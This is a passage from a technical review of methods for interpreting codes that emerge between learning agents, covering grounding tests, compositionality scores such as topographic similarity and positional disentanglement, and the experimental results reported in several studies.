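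Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, studied two agents that had to reach a treasure at the same moment in a 5×5 grid. Each agent could see its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and it sent one of four symbols at every step. One group of agents developed its own code, while another had to use a fixed rule in which each symbol stood for the treasure's quadrant relative to the sender. The agents with their own code were faster, averaging 28.7 steps per episode against 43.2. A probing classifier predicted the sender's situation from its symbols with 58% accuracy for the agents' own code and 100% for the fixed rule, compared with 25% by chance.

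Zhang concludes that the emergent code was related to the task but opaque. However, the classifier's 58% accuracy may be closer to the maximum than it looks. Two of the four symbols made up 77% of the traffic. If the four situations were equally common, each accounted for 25% of cases, so a classifier that saw one symbol at a time could get at most 25% of all cases right from any one symbol. The two common symbols could contribute at most 50% and the other two at most 23%, for a ceiling of 73%. Some of the paper's measurements also need checking, since it reports an entropy of 2.6 bits, but a four-symbol code can have at most 2.

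### Trying the code on unfamiliar inputs

If a symbol stands for "dog", a sender should be able to use it for a dog it has never seen, and should have no use for it when there are no objects. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) tested the second expectation with the random-noise replication mentioned earlier, which covered both versions of Lazaridou and colleagues' game. The percentages below are average rewards, and guessing would give 50%.

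| Agents trained on | Same photographs for both agents | Different photographs of the same things | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents did very well on noise even when they had trained on different photographs, a setup meant to make them communicate about kinds of thing. Both sets of agents did better on noise than on different photographs of the same objects. This shows that their code could work without information about objects, and it makes explanations like the brightness one much more plausible for the above-chance purity scores. Information about objects may still have played a part when the agents were looking at photographs.

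Bouchacourt and Baroni also measured how similar each pair of images was in the sender's internal representation and in the receiver's, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities. In the 96 runs out of 100 in which agents trained on the same photographs learned to communicate, this correlation averaged 0.98, so the two agents had come to represent the images in almost the same way. But the correlation between either agent's similarities and those of the original input was only 0.33. The input came from a network trained to recognise objects, so its similarities reflect what the photographs show reasonably well. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender.

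In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) found a way to discourage codes of this kind. Their agents learned to process images from scratch, using 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The sender chose one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. In half of the set-ups, the experimenters randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the images during training, so the two agents saw different versions of the same target. The experimenters also varied whether the agents shared a vision network.

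Dessì and colleagues used normalised mutual information (nMI) to measure how well symbols matched categories. This is the mutual information between symbols and categories divided by the average of their entropies, so it runs from 0 to 1. They tested the agents on new photographs from the training categories, on 80 categories the agents had never seen, and on noise.

| Images altered in training | Vision network | Familiar categories | New categories | Noise | nMI, familiar categories |
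|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| No | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% | No significant association |
| Yes | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Yes | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

Altering the images reduced the agents' accuracy on noise to chance and lowered their accuracy on familiar categories by about 10 points. The agents in the second row were the most accurate on real images, including new categories, but their symbols had no detectable relationship with categories. So success on unseen objects shows that a code is general, but a code based on low-level features can be general too. Both the noise test and the comparison with labels are needed to tell whether a code is based on low-level features or on categories.

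For the agents in the third row, Dessì and colleagues looked at random photographs that had received the same symbol. Some symbols had clear themes that don't correspond to a single English word, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors. One seemed to cover things that glow in the dark. The agents' nMI of 0.58 was almost as high as the 0.59 from an algorithm for grouping images. Dessì and colleagues call the protocol partially interpretable, which seems right. People are good at finding a theme in pictures that are already grouped, so a stricter test would be to have them predict which new pictures will get a given symbol.

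### Changing one property at a time

A more direct test is to change one property of the sender's input, keep everything else the same and see which symbols change. In Protocol 2, turning the red circle blue changes the message from "aa" to "ba", and turning the red square blue changes it from "bb" to "ab". Only the first symbol changes in both cases, so the first symbol responds to colour, a link that PMI did not detect at all. But there is no fixed symbol for red, because the first symbol is "a" for the red circle and "b" for the red square.

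This is easy with drawings generated by a program but much harder with photographs, since recolouring a car also changes the brightness of the image, and removing a dog leaves a gap the network may react to. The alterations Dessì and colleagues used in training work on a similar principle. A code that depends on exact pixel values won't be much use if the receiver's copy of the target has different ones.

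Bouchacourt and Baroni ran a similar test on 1,000 pairs of noise inputs, swapping which input was the target. The sender's most likely symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. They see this as evidence that the sender compares the two inputs rather than classifying the target by its own properties. The result is suggestive, but a sender that named each input separately would also change its symbol whenever the two inputs had different names. If it used 100 symbols equally often, that would happen for 99% of random pairs. A better test would keep the target and replace only the other input, because a sender that names the target by its own properties would then keep the same symbol.

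### Extracting rules automatically

All of this takes a lot of manual work. Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD), an algorithm from Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, automates part of it by searching messages for patterns that go with particular properties:

1. Choose a property, such as colour, and group the messages by its value. For Protocol 1, "aa" and "ab" go into the red group, and "ba" and "bb" into the blue group.
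2. In each group, find the positions that hold the same symbol in every message. In the red group the first symbol is always "a", and in the blue group it is always "b".
3. If several positions vary together, record the combination of symbols as a possible marker of the property.
4. Discard positions that hold the same symbol in every group, since they can't distinguish one value from another.

For Protocol 1, this gives the correct rule that an initial "a" means red and an initial "b" means blue. For Protocol 2, the second step yields no rule for colour because both positions vary within each group.

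Vanderplaetse and colleagues applied ASRD to ten senders on each of two sets of images. The first set consists of drawings of two shapes, each a cross, circle, square, filled circle or filled square, with the second shape in one of four directions from the first. In the set-up they describe most fully, seven of the ten message positions never changed, and the other three carried some information about the shapes. For example, three 10s in a row went with a filled circle and a filled square, but didn't show which was which. ASRD found no rule for the spatial relation between the shapes.

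That rule may be missing because the messages don't encode the relation. This set-up averaged the image features in a way that can lose spatial detail, and receivers chose the right image only 23.5% of the time. Or the messages may encode the relation in a form that ASRD doesn't look for, as with colour in Protocol 2. A probe trained on the full messages would help decide between these explanations.

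The second set consists of photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas and wheels, cropped from larger scenes. Receivers were right 94 to 95% of the time on this set. ASRD found between 12 and 25 rules per sender, although the images had 96 labelled attributes. One sender's rules covered nearly whole messages, such as a long combination of symbols for skateboarding, so the algorithm had no smaller reusable parts to pick out. Natural images are also difficult for ASRD because its second step allows no exceptions. It would miss a symbol that went with a property 99% of the time, while PMI would pick it up.

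### Words with a readable definition

Another approach is to build agents that store the meaning of each word in a form people can read. *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, by Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues, introduces a method in which a population of agents gradually settles on a vocabulary through local interactions, with no central control. For each word, an agent stores a prototype, which lists the relevant features of the data with a typical value, a spread and a weight for each. In an experiment on the chemistry of wines, agents developed the word "zapose", whose prototype had a typical residual sugar value of 0.137 and a spread of 0.012. An analyst can see that the word applies to wines within a narrow range of sugar content.

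The groups have since tested their approach on 37 datasets, including NASA data on planets outside the solar system and images of birds and faces, according to *总编辑圈点丨没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (张, 2026), a news report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The agents form new words, adjust the concepts attached to them and revise their usage depending on whether communication succeeds. One motivation is that human languages may poorly suit what machines can sense, such as distances from a laser scanner or readings from a chemical sensor.

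Prototypes avoid much of the guesswork in the other methods, because the analyst can look up which features matter for a word. But this works only for agents designed to have prototypes, and a prototype is only as readable as its features. A feature like "residual sugar" is clear, but one taken from the middle of a vision network may not correspond to anything a person could name.

### Properties nobody listed

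Tables, PMI, probes and ASRD can only find properties that the analyst has listed. If a symbol stands for something else, it will look meaningless or, worse, like a noisy signal for a listed property that correlates with the real one. This may have happened with Zhang's probe, whose four classes seem to have been the directions used by the fixed rule. Agents that have to arrive together could also benefit from signalling how far away they are, and a perfectly regular code for distance could do badly on a test about direction.

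Adding properties to the list can help. Vanderplaetse and colleagues included derived properties, and one of these, "both shapes are filled", allowed ASRD to interpret the three 10s. Listing the shapes individually would not have been enough, since the message didn't identify them. But the number of possible derived properties grows very quickly, and as the list gets longer, more associations will appear by chance.

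Some codes depend on the whole scene, so even a complete list of the target's own properties would be insufficient. The neural agents in Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, which also comes from Brussels and Namur, use such a code by design. A speaker gives each symbol $w$ a score for how much better it fits the target $e_t$ than it fits any other object in the scene:

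$$\delta(w) = \mathrm{sim}(e_t, w) - \max_{j \neq t} \mathrm{sim}(e_j, w)$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the learned similarity between an object and a symbol, and the agents use a smooth approximation of the maximum. Suppose one symbol has a similarity of 0.9 to a dog, 0.8 to a cat and 0.1 to a car, while another has 0.6 to the dog and 0.1 to each of the others. When the dog appears with the cat, the first symbol scores 0.1 and the second scores 0.5, so the speaker will favour the second. When the dog appears with the car, the scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so the speaker will favour the first. An analyst who recorded only the targets would conclude that the speaker was using two symbols for dogs at random.

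Even a property on the list can be impossible to separate from another. If every bird in the data is in front of the sky, the analyst can't tell whether a symbol stands for birds or for sky by counting how often symbols and labels occur together. The analyst also needs pictures of birds indoors and of empty skies. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that a version of this problem affects all translation.

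### Success without a shared code

Grounding tests usually assume that all agents use a symbol in the same way. That assumption fails for the fully mismatched pairs in Kondylidis and colleagues' experiment, where the two agents used each signal in opposite ways. If an analyst pools both agents' messages, each signal occurs equally often with each state, so its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with both states is 0. Analyzing each agent's messages separately would show a perfect association of 1 bit for each agent.

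This can happen because each agent learns sending and receiving separately. When it sends, it adds the reward to a running total for the signal and the state it saw. When it receives, it adds the reward to a total for the signal and the action it took. Each agent's way of sending has to fit the other's way of receiving, but nothing requires an agent to send and receive in the same way. In about 40% of the two-agent runs, the receiver almost always did what the sender would have done with the same signal, and in another 40% it almost never did.

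A third agent, C, removes this freedom if everyone plays with everyone from the start. C has only one way of receiving messages, so A and B must send in the same way for it to work with both. B's way of receiving already fits A's way of sending, so it now also fits B's own. Whether all the agents play with each other matters as much as how many there are. When Kondylidis and colleagues kept two of three agents apart during training, the group again reached nearly full reward, but the agents interpreted signals differently about half of the time. When the two then played each other, the average reward fell, and it was still only 0.71 after another 10,000 episodes. Four agents divided into two groups did no better.

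Mismatches of this kind also occur between neural agents. Lazaridou and Baroni describe two agents that had to agree on the best tool for a piece of fruit. Either agent could be the one that knew the fruit or the one that knew the tools, and they used different codes for the same meanings depending on who had which role. Lazaridou and Baroni also report work in which adding a third agent was enough to produce a shared code.

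Toquebiau and colleagues' training method discourages such mismatches. Every agent both speaks and listens, both agents see the same scene, and the listener is given the target if it guesses wrong. The listener also trains itself to produce the symbol it has just heard for that target, which ties its speaking to its listening. They calculate the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same scene, and find that languages with more agreement are easier to learn. The mismatched pairs in Kondylidis and colleagues' experiment would score 0 on this measure despite their perfect rewards. Two agents that both compared brightness would score 100%, but an analyst would still need the noise test to find out what their symbols referred to.

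## Do the parts of a message have meanings of their own?

A grounding test can show that "ba" goes with blue circles without showing whether "b" means anything by itself. A language is compositional if the meaning of a whole message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. English mostly works this way, so anyone who knows "blue" and "circle" can understand "blue circle" the first time they hear it. Compositional codes are easier to interpret because a dictionary of parts is shorter than a dictionary of whole messages and, unlike it, helps with messages nobody has seen before. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a code with a word for each needs 200 entries, while a code with an unrelated message for every object needs 10,000.

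Linguists usually define compositionality by assuming that the words and grammar are already known, and they treat it as all or nothing. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* that neither assumption suits emergent codes, so researchers have come up with scores for compositionality instead.

### Three scores for two protocols

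The standard score is topographic similarity (topsim), which rests on the idea that in a compositional code, similar things get similar messages. The analyst takes every pair of situations, measures how different the situations are and how different their messages are, and correlates the two lists:

$$\text{topsim} = \rho\big(d_X(x_i, x_j),\; d_M(m_i, m_j)\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, and $d_X$ is the number of properties that differ. The edit distance $d_M$ is the fewest symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other.

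In Protocol 1, the messages for the red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square are "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb". In Protocol 2, they are "aa", "bb", "ba" and "ab". This gives six pairs:

| Pair | Properties that differ | Edits, Protocol 1 | Edits, Protocol 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
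| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For Protocol 1, the columns match exactly and topsim is 1. For Protocol 2, each column has four 1s and two 2s, so its average is 4/3 and its entries are either 1/3 below average or 2/3 above. Two pairs have a 1 in both columns and contribute +1/9 each. The other four have a 1 in one column and a 2 in the other, and contribute −2/9 each. The total is −2/3. Dividing by 4/3, the sum of squared deviations in either column, gives a topsim of −0.5. (Ranks give the same answer here because each column has only two values.)

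Chaabouni and colleagues added two scores that look for more specific kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement (posdis) is high if each position in the message is informative about only one property:

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the message, $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$, and $a_1^j$ and $a_2^j$ are the properties that symbol carries the most and second most information about. In Protocol 1, the first symbol carries 1 bit about colour and 0 about shape, and its entropy is 1 bit, so it scores (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The second symbol does the same for shape, so posdis is 1. In Protocol 2, the second symbol also scores 1, but the first carries 0 bits about either property and scores 0, so posdis is 0.5.

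Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) ignores order, as English does with "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats". It uses the same formula, but replaces $s_j$ with $n_j$, the number of times symbol $j$ occurs in the message, and averages over the $V$ symbols in the vocabulary:

$$\text{bosdis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\frac{I(n_j; a_1^j) - I(n_j; a_2^j)}{H(n_j)}$$

In both protocols, the number of "a"s is 2 for one object, 1 for two objects and 0 for the last, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. In Protocol 1, this number carries 0.5 bits about colour and 0.5 about shape. The difference is 0 for "a" and also for "b", so bosdis is 0. In Protocol 2, both blue objects have exactly one "a" and neither red object does, so the number carries 1 bit about colour and 0.5 about shape. Each symbol scores (1 − 0.5)/1.5, so bosdis is one third.

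| Score | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 1/3 |

Protocol 1 scores low in the last row even though it is the more natural code. It uses "a" for both red and circle and relies on position to tell them apart, but bosdis ignores position. A low score on one of these measures shows only that a code lacks the kind of structure that measure detects. The scores are also not closely correlated for trained agents' codes. Across all the successful runs in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was 0.08 between topsim and posdis, 0.38 between topsim and bosdis, and 0.31 between posdis and bosdis.

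A perfect posdis of 1 shows that no position mixes properties, but not that every symbol is a word. One of the miniature languages that Chaabouni and colleagues wrote by hand to compare the measures has a posdis of 1, yet it uses two symbols to express its first property. It writes that property's values as "00", "01", "20" and "21", so neither symbol names a value by itself.

### Rebuilding the messages from parts

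Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, takes a more direct approach, which is to try to build the messages out of parts and see how far off the best attempt is. The analyst supplies the structure of each situation (here, a colour and a shape), a rule $*$ for combining parts, and a distance $\delta$ between messages. An algorithm then looks for the best part $\eta$ to assign to each property. With two properties, the tree reconstruction error (TRE) is

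$$\text{TRE} = \min_{\eta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\big(m_i,\; \eta_{\text{colour}(i)} * \eta_{\text{shape}(i)}\big).$$

For more complex situations, the algorithm applies the rule repeatedly, following a tree that shows how the properties group together. A lower error means a more compositional code.

Suppose the rule is to write a symbol for the colour and then a symbol for the shape, and $\delta$ counts wrong symbols. Protocol 1 has a TRE of 0. Protocol 2 has a TRE of 0.5, because the second symbol is always right but the first is wrong for two of the four objects, whatever symbols the algorithm picks for red and blue.

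Under another rule, the second symbol gives the shape, and the first is the same symbol if the object is red or the other symbol if it is blue. This rule reproduces Protocol 2 exactly, so TRE falls to 0. Red now means something like "repeat" and blue something like "switch". The rule is unusual but regular, so an agent that knew it and had learned "c" for triangles could work out that a red triangle is "cc" without having seen one.

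Andreas proves that if every situation has its own description, some combining rule always gives a tree reconstruction error (TRE) of 0, because the rule can be a list of all the messages. The analyst therefore has to commit to a limited set of rules in advance, and a low TRE means only that the messages are compositional according to those rules.

Low error can also come from a useless code. A sender that always sends "aa" has a TRE of 0, because every property can be assigned the part "a". Andreas found this in 100 sender-receiver pairs that had to communicate about two objects with two properties each. Pairs with lower TRE had a smaller gap between their rewards in training and on new combinations (a correlation of 0.50), but they also tended to earn less overall (a correlation of 0.57), largely because many of the codes with low error were trivial. So TRE is only informative alongside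 the reward.

### Changing one symbol

All the scores so far come from a record of situations and messages. The simplest intervention on part of a message is one-symbol substitution, which means replacing one symbol, leaving the rest alone and seeing how the receiver's choice changes. With two symbols and four messages, every case is easy to try.

| Symbol replaced | Protocol 1, colour changes | Protocol 1, shape changes | Protocol 2, colour changes | Protocol 2, shape changes |
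|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Second | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Substitution and correlation agree for Protocol 1 but contradict each other for Protocol 2. In Protocol 2, neither symbol alone carries any information about colour, but replacing either one changes the colour the receiver picks.

This happens because the direction of the effect depends on the other symbol. If the second symbol is "a", changing the first from "a" to "b" turns red into blue. If the second symbol is "b", the same change turns blue into red. The two cases cancel out in a correlation, which averages over them, but substitution detects the effect because it doesn't average.

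It is therefore easier to show that a symbol matters than to show that it has a meaning of its own. If it has its own meaning, replacing it with a given symbol should have the same effect whatever the rest of the message is. Changing the first "a" to "b" always turns red into blue in Protocol 1, but in Protocol 2 the effect depends on the rest of the message.

The opposite contradiction can also occur, as it did for the receiver with its own camera. If Protocol 1 had a third symbol that just repeated the first, that symbol would carry a full bit about colour, but replacing it would have no effect if the receiver ignored it.

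In trained codes, substituting one symbol often produces a message the sender never sends, so this test has the same problem with unfamiliar inputs as other perturbation tests. Some of Chaabouni and colleagues' agents had a million possible messages for 10,000 inputs, so at least 99% of the messages went unused. It is safer to start with substitutions that turn one message the sender uses into another, if there are enough of them.

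### Searching for words

A score doesn't provide a dictionary. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, try to produce both at once. They count how often each word $w$ (their term for a single symbol) occurs when the sender has to convey each concept $c$, such as "red", and call this count $q_{wc}$. They then look for the one-to-one pairing $B$ of words and concepts with the highest total count:

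$$\text{CBM} = \frac{1}{Q}\,\max_{B}\sum_{(w,c)\in B} q_{wc}$$

$Q$ adds up the larger of two counts for each message, its number of words and its number of concepts. The pairing serves as the dictionary, and a score of 1 means the agents had exactly one word for each concept.

Their agents played a game in which the sender conveys a rule, such as "red triangles", and the receiver picks out all the objects that fit it. In a version with 50 concepts and one concept per rule, the researchers compared two kinds of channel. The first had an accuracy of 86%, a topsim of 0.45 and a matching score of 0.38. The second had an accuracy of 92%, a topsim of only 0.07 and a matching score of 0.73. Topsim was therefore higher for the code that would make the worse dictionary. The matching shows that this code did worse because its sender used only 18 words, which left 55% of the concepts without one.

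But those messages had one word each, so they tested only naming. When rules could combine up to four concepts, the matching score was 0.24 with the first channel and 0.23 with the second.

One-to-one matching has limitations too. It penalizes synonyms and assumes that each word is one symbol long. It also ignores position, so it would not give Protocol 1 a perfect score. Protocol 1 has two symbols for four properties, so at most two of the properties can be matched.

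Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, drop the last assumption. Their algorithm looks for morphemes, the smallest pieces of a language that have a meaning, like "un-" and "happy" in "unhappy". It works like this:

1. List every string of neighbouring symbols that occurs in the messages, and every combination of properties that occurs in the situations.
2. For each string and each combination, calculate the mutual information between two yes-or-no facts: whether a message contains the string, and whether its situation has those properties.
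3. Add the pair with the highest value to the dictionary.
4. Delete that string and those properties wherever they occur together, then go back to step 2 with what is left.

Boldt and Mortensen tested the algorithm on artificial languages they had generated with known morphemes, and it did much better than methods borrowed from machine translation. They also tried it on English captions for photographs with labelled objects. It matched "stop sign" as a unit with the label for stop signs, and "skier" with the labels for a person and skis. It produced entries like "32" for "circle", "7, 7" for "not blue" and "6, 12, 6, 12" for "green or yellow" when they applied it to a code that neural agents developed to describe sets of coloured shapes.

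In all five emergent codes that Boldt and Mortensen analysed, there was more synonymy (several forms for one meaning) than ambiguity (several meanings for one form). This makes sense because ambiguity lowers the agents' reward and synonymy doesn't. A typical morpheme covered between 1.01 and 1.55 properties, which suggests that the codes were fairly compositional. But the code whose morphemes came closest to one property each had the lowest topsim of the five, at 0.04. As Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge, five codes are too few to say much about how the two measures are related.

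The algorithm would analyze Protocol 1 incorrectly. It searches for strings anywhere in the message, so it doesn't distinguish an "a" in first position from an "a" in second. The mutual information between "contains an a" and "is red" is 0.31 bits, compared with 0.81 bits between "contains aa" and "is a red circle". The algorithm would therefore list four whole messages as morphemes and find no parts within them. Boldt and Mortensen mention that one could add patterns that specify a position, but this would make the search much larger.

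### What it took to get a compositional code

Most of this machinery is needed because agents don't develop compositional codes by default, as Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) found in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. One of their agents, the answerer, sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The other, the questioner, cannot see the object but has to report two of its properties, such as shape and then colour. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. Both agents get a reward of 1 if both properties are right and −10 otherwise. The experimenters kept about a fifth of the objects out of training and made the set-up more restrictive in steps.

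| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers first round | New objects, both properties right | New objects, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Accuracy on the training objects was 100% in every row. Guessing would get both properties right about 6% of the time and at least one right 44% of the time.

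When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer's replies mostly didn't depend on the questions, and its two replies together identified the object. For example, "14, 31" and "40, 1" both meant a filled red triangle. The second set-up was supposed to prevent this by allowing only one question symbol for each kind of property and one reply symbol for each of the 12 values. Instead, the questioner's first symbol conveyed which two properties it needed. The answerer's two replies together picked out one of the 16 possible combinations, and the second reply had no meaning apart from the first. This was possible because two replies from 12 symbols allow 144 pairs, more than enough for 16 combinations.

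The agents used individual symbols consistently only in the last set-up. The questioner used "X" to ask about colour, "Y" about shape and "Z" about style. The answerer's "1" meant blue after "X" and triangle after "Y". The answerer's symbols had fixed meanings only for a given question, much like "yes" in English.

Kottur and colleagues changed the answerer's vocabulary and its memory together, so their results don't show which change mattered. In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) tried the changes separately. For single pairs of agents, removing memory made no difference, which suggests that the vocabulary change mattered.

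Cogswell and colleagues also criticised the test. Kottur and colleagues had reported no variation between runs, and Cogswell and colleagues found considerable variation. A code could also pass the test without having words for single properties. If agents had one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled", they could use both to describe a filled red triangle they had never seen. Cogswell and colleagues therefore excluded from training every object with certain pairs of properties, such as everything that was both green and dotted.

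On this harder test, they also encouraged compositional codes by replacing some agents in a population of ten with untrained ones at regular intervals. Codes that newcomers learn slowly tend to disappear. In the best case, accuracy on the new combinations rose from 13% to 46%. It made no consistent difference whether the experimenters replaced the oldest agents, the worst ones or random ones.

### Scores and new combinations

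Both of these studies use success on new combinations as a sign of compositionality. Chaabouni and colleagues asked whether such success is correlated with compositionality. In their game, the input has two to four properties with 4 to 100 possible values each, and the receiver has to reconstruct all of them from a message of three to eight symbols. They trained the agents on 90% of the combinations and tested them on the rest, usually with ten runs for each configuration of the game. They analysed only the runs in which the agents got more than 99.9% of the training inputs right.

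The number of possible inputs mattered most, with a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on new combinations. The variety of combinations in the examples also mattered. With about 10,000 examples drawn from inputs with two properties, accuracy was 92.7% when each property had 100 values, 66.7% with 140 and 22.8% with 200. With 200 values, the agents saw each value alongside a much smaller share of the other property's values, so they had less evidence that the two properties were separate. This is a good reason to be careful with results from tiny worlds like Kottur and colleagues' world of 64 objects.

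Compositionality scores had little relation to accuracy on new combinations. Only four of 141 settings had a significant correlation between accuracy and any of the three scores, about as many as would be expected by chance from 423 tests at a 1% threshold.

On its own, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because with ten runs a rank correlation has to be about 0.8 to pass that threshold. The tests would have missed a moderate relationship. The spread of scores among successful codes is stronger evidence. In one setting with two properties of 100 values each, codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had posdis scores from 0.02 to 0.72 and topsim scores from 0.11 to 0.64.

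High scores were more informative than low ones. Of the codes with a posdis above 0.5, 90% reached at least 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 50% of those with a bosdis above 0.5 and 11% of those with a topsim above 0.5. These percentages pool all the settings, including small ones in which agents hardly ever succeeded on new combinations, so they partly reflect which settings tend to produce high scores. Even so, a high posdis, unlike a high topsim, is a decent reason to expect a code to work on new combinations. A low score on either measure is no reason to expect failure.

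The scores did predict how easily new receivers learned a code. Chaabouni and colleagues froze the senders and trained new receivers from scratch. In the same setting, the correlation between posdis and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers like the originals, 0.71 for smaller ones and 0.35 for a different kind of network. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) dispute the link with speed as well in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, but they used hand-written codes, which may not resemble the ones agents develop.

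To see how a code can work without a high score, Chaabouni and colleagues gave receivers altered messages from two codes that had over 99% accuracy on new combinations. They shuffled the symbols in some positions between messages, so those positions still held ordinary symbols, but usually the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of values the receiver still got right.

| Alteration | Code with posdis 0.70: property 1 | Property 2 | Code with posdis 0.05: property 1 | Property 2 |
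|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only position 1 intact | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Only position 2 intact | 1 | 68 | 4 | 4 |
| Only position 3 intact | 89 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Position 1 shuffled | 89 | 69 | 31 | 18 |
| Position 2 shuffled | 100 | 3 | 30 | 25 |
| Position 3 shuffled | 1 | 100 | 15 | 20 |

In the first code, position 3 mostly gives property 1 and position 2 mostly gives property 2. Position 1 is almost useless alone, but shuffling it lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points on one property and 31 on the other. Position 2 uses only 96 symbols for 100 values, so some symbols are ambiguous, and position 1 distinguishes between the possible values. In the second code, every position affects both properties and none is much use by itself.

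### Regular codes with low scores

One reply to Chaabouni and colleagues is that the codes were compositional but the scores didn't detect it. Conklin and Smith (2023) argue in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* that emergent codes vary in the way human languages do, and that this variation lowers existing scores even when a code has structure. They measure four kinds of variation: synonyms, homonyms (one symbol with several meanings), different word orders, and entanglement, where one position carries information about several properties.

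It is easy to check that the scores do punish harmless variation. Suppose the sender in Protocol 1 starts using "a" and "c" at random for red. Nothing becomes ambiguous, but the entropy of the first position rises from 1 to 1.5 bits while its information about colour stays at 1. That position's score drops to 0.67 and posdis to 0.83. Free word order does more damage. If red, blue, circle and square each have their own symbol and the sender puts colour first half of the time, the first symbol carries 0.5 bits about colour and 0.5 about shape. Posdis is then 0, although anyone with a four-word dictionary could read every message. (Bosdis is 1, as it should be.)

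Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments left room for this kind of variation, because in the larger settings agents needed on average about six times as many possible messages as inputs to learn the task. Boldt and Mortensen's finding that synonyms are common also fits. Conklin and Smith report that early in training, variation was related to how well agents handled new combinations, but that this relationship disappeared as the codes became regular enough. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) concludes that a code doesn't have to minimise variation to generalise. Smaller networks produced more regular codes.

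The strength of this reply depends on the kind of variation. Each symbol still has a meaning of its own in a code with synonyms or free word order, but not in an entangled one. Calling an entangled code "compositional with variation" comes close to the problem Andreas identified, where a loose enough rule makes every code compositional. In the code with a posdis of 0.05, shuffling the symbols within each message cut accuracy to 2% and 4% on the two properties, so free word order can't be the reason for the low score. Synonyms might be part of the reason, but the shuffling results look much more like entanglement.

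The four measures may also be somewhat unstable. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) used them to compare training methods on two datasets and found no clear trend, except for a small drop in entanglement with one method.

A code can also be systematic without giving each symbol a meaning of its own. The simplest example is Protocol 2, which follows a rule of repeating or switching the shape symbol. An analyst who suspects such a rule can fit one to some of the messages and use it to predict the rest. If the predictions are right, the code is regular, whatever its posdis.

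### What the receiver has learned

Calculating topsim or posdis doesn't involve the receiver, so a high score can't show that the receiver understands the parts. If the receiver of Protocol 1 had memorised the four messages as unrelated wholes, the scores would be the same. Even one-symbol substitution wouldn't reveal the memorisation, because every substitution turns one memorised message into another.

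The philosopher Travis LaCroix has argued that receivers in standard signalling games do not learn separate meanings for the parts of a message. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) sets out the argument with an example about a professor who is equally likely to wear a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender signals the garment and another signals the colour. The receiver has an urn for each pair of signals and learns by adding balls, as in Skyrms's model. Once everyone has learned the code, the receiver always identifies the right outfit.

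Now the second sender starts sending "rouge" instead of "red". A person who heard "rouge dress" would still know it was a dress, but the receiver gets no information from the message because it has no urn for that pair, and its urns for "red dress" and "blue dress" don't help. Half of the messages contain the new word, and each loses all 2 bits it used to carry, so the average loss is 1 bit. A receiver that decoded each word separately would lose only the 1 bit about colour in those messages, an average loss of half a bit. LaCroix concludes that structure in the messages is not enough to explain how compositional language evolved.

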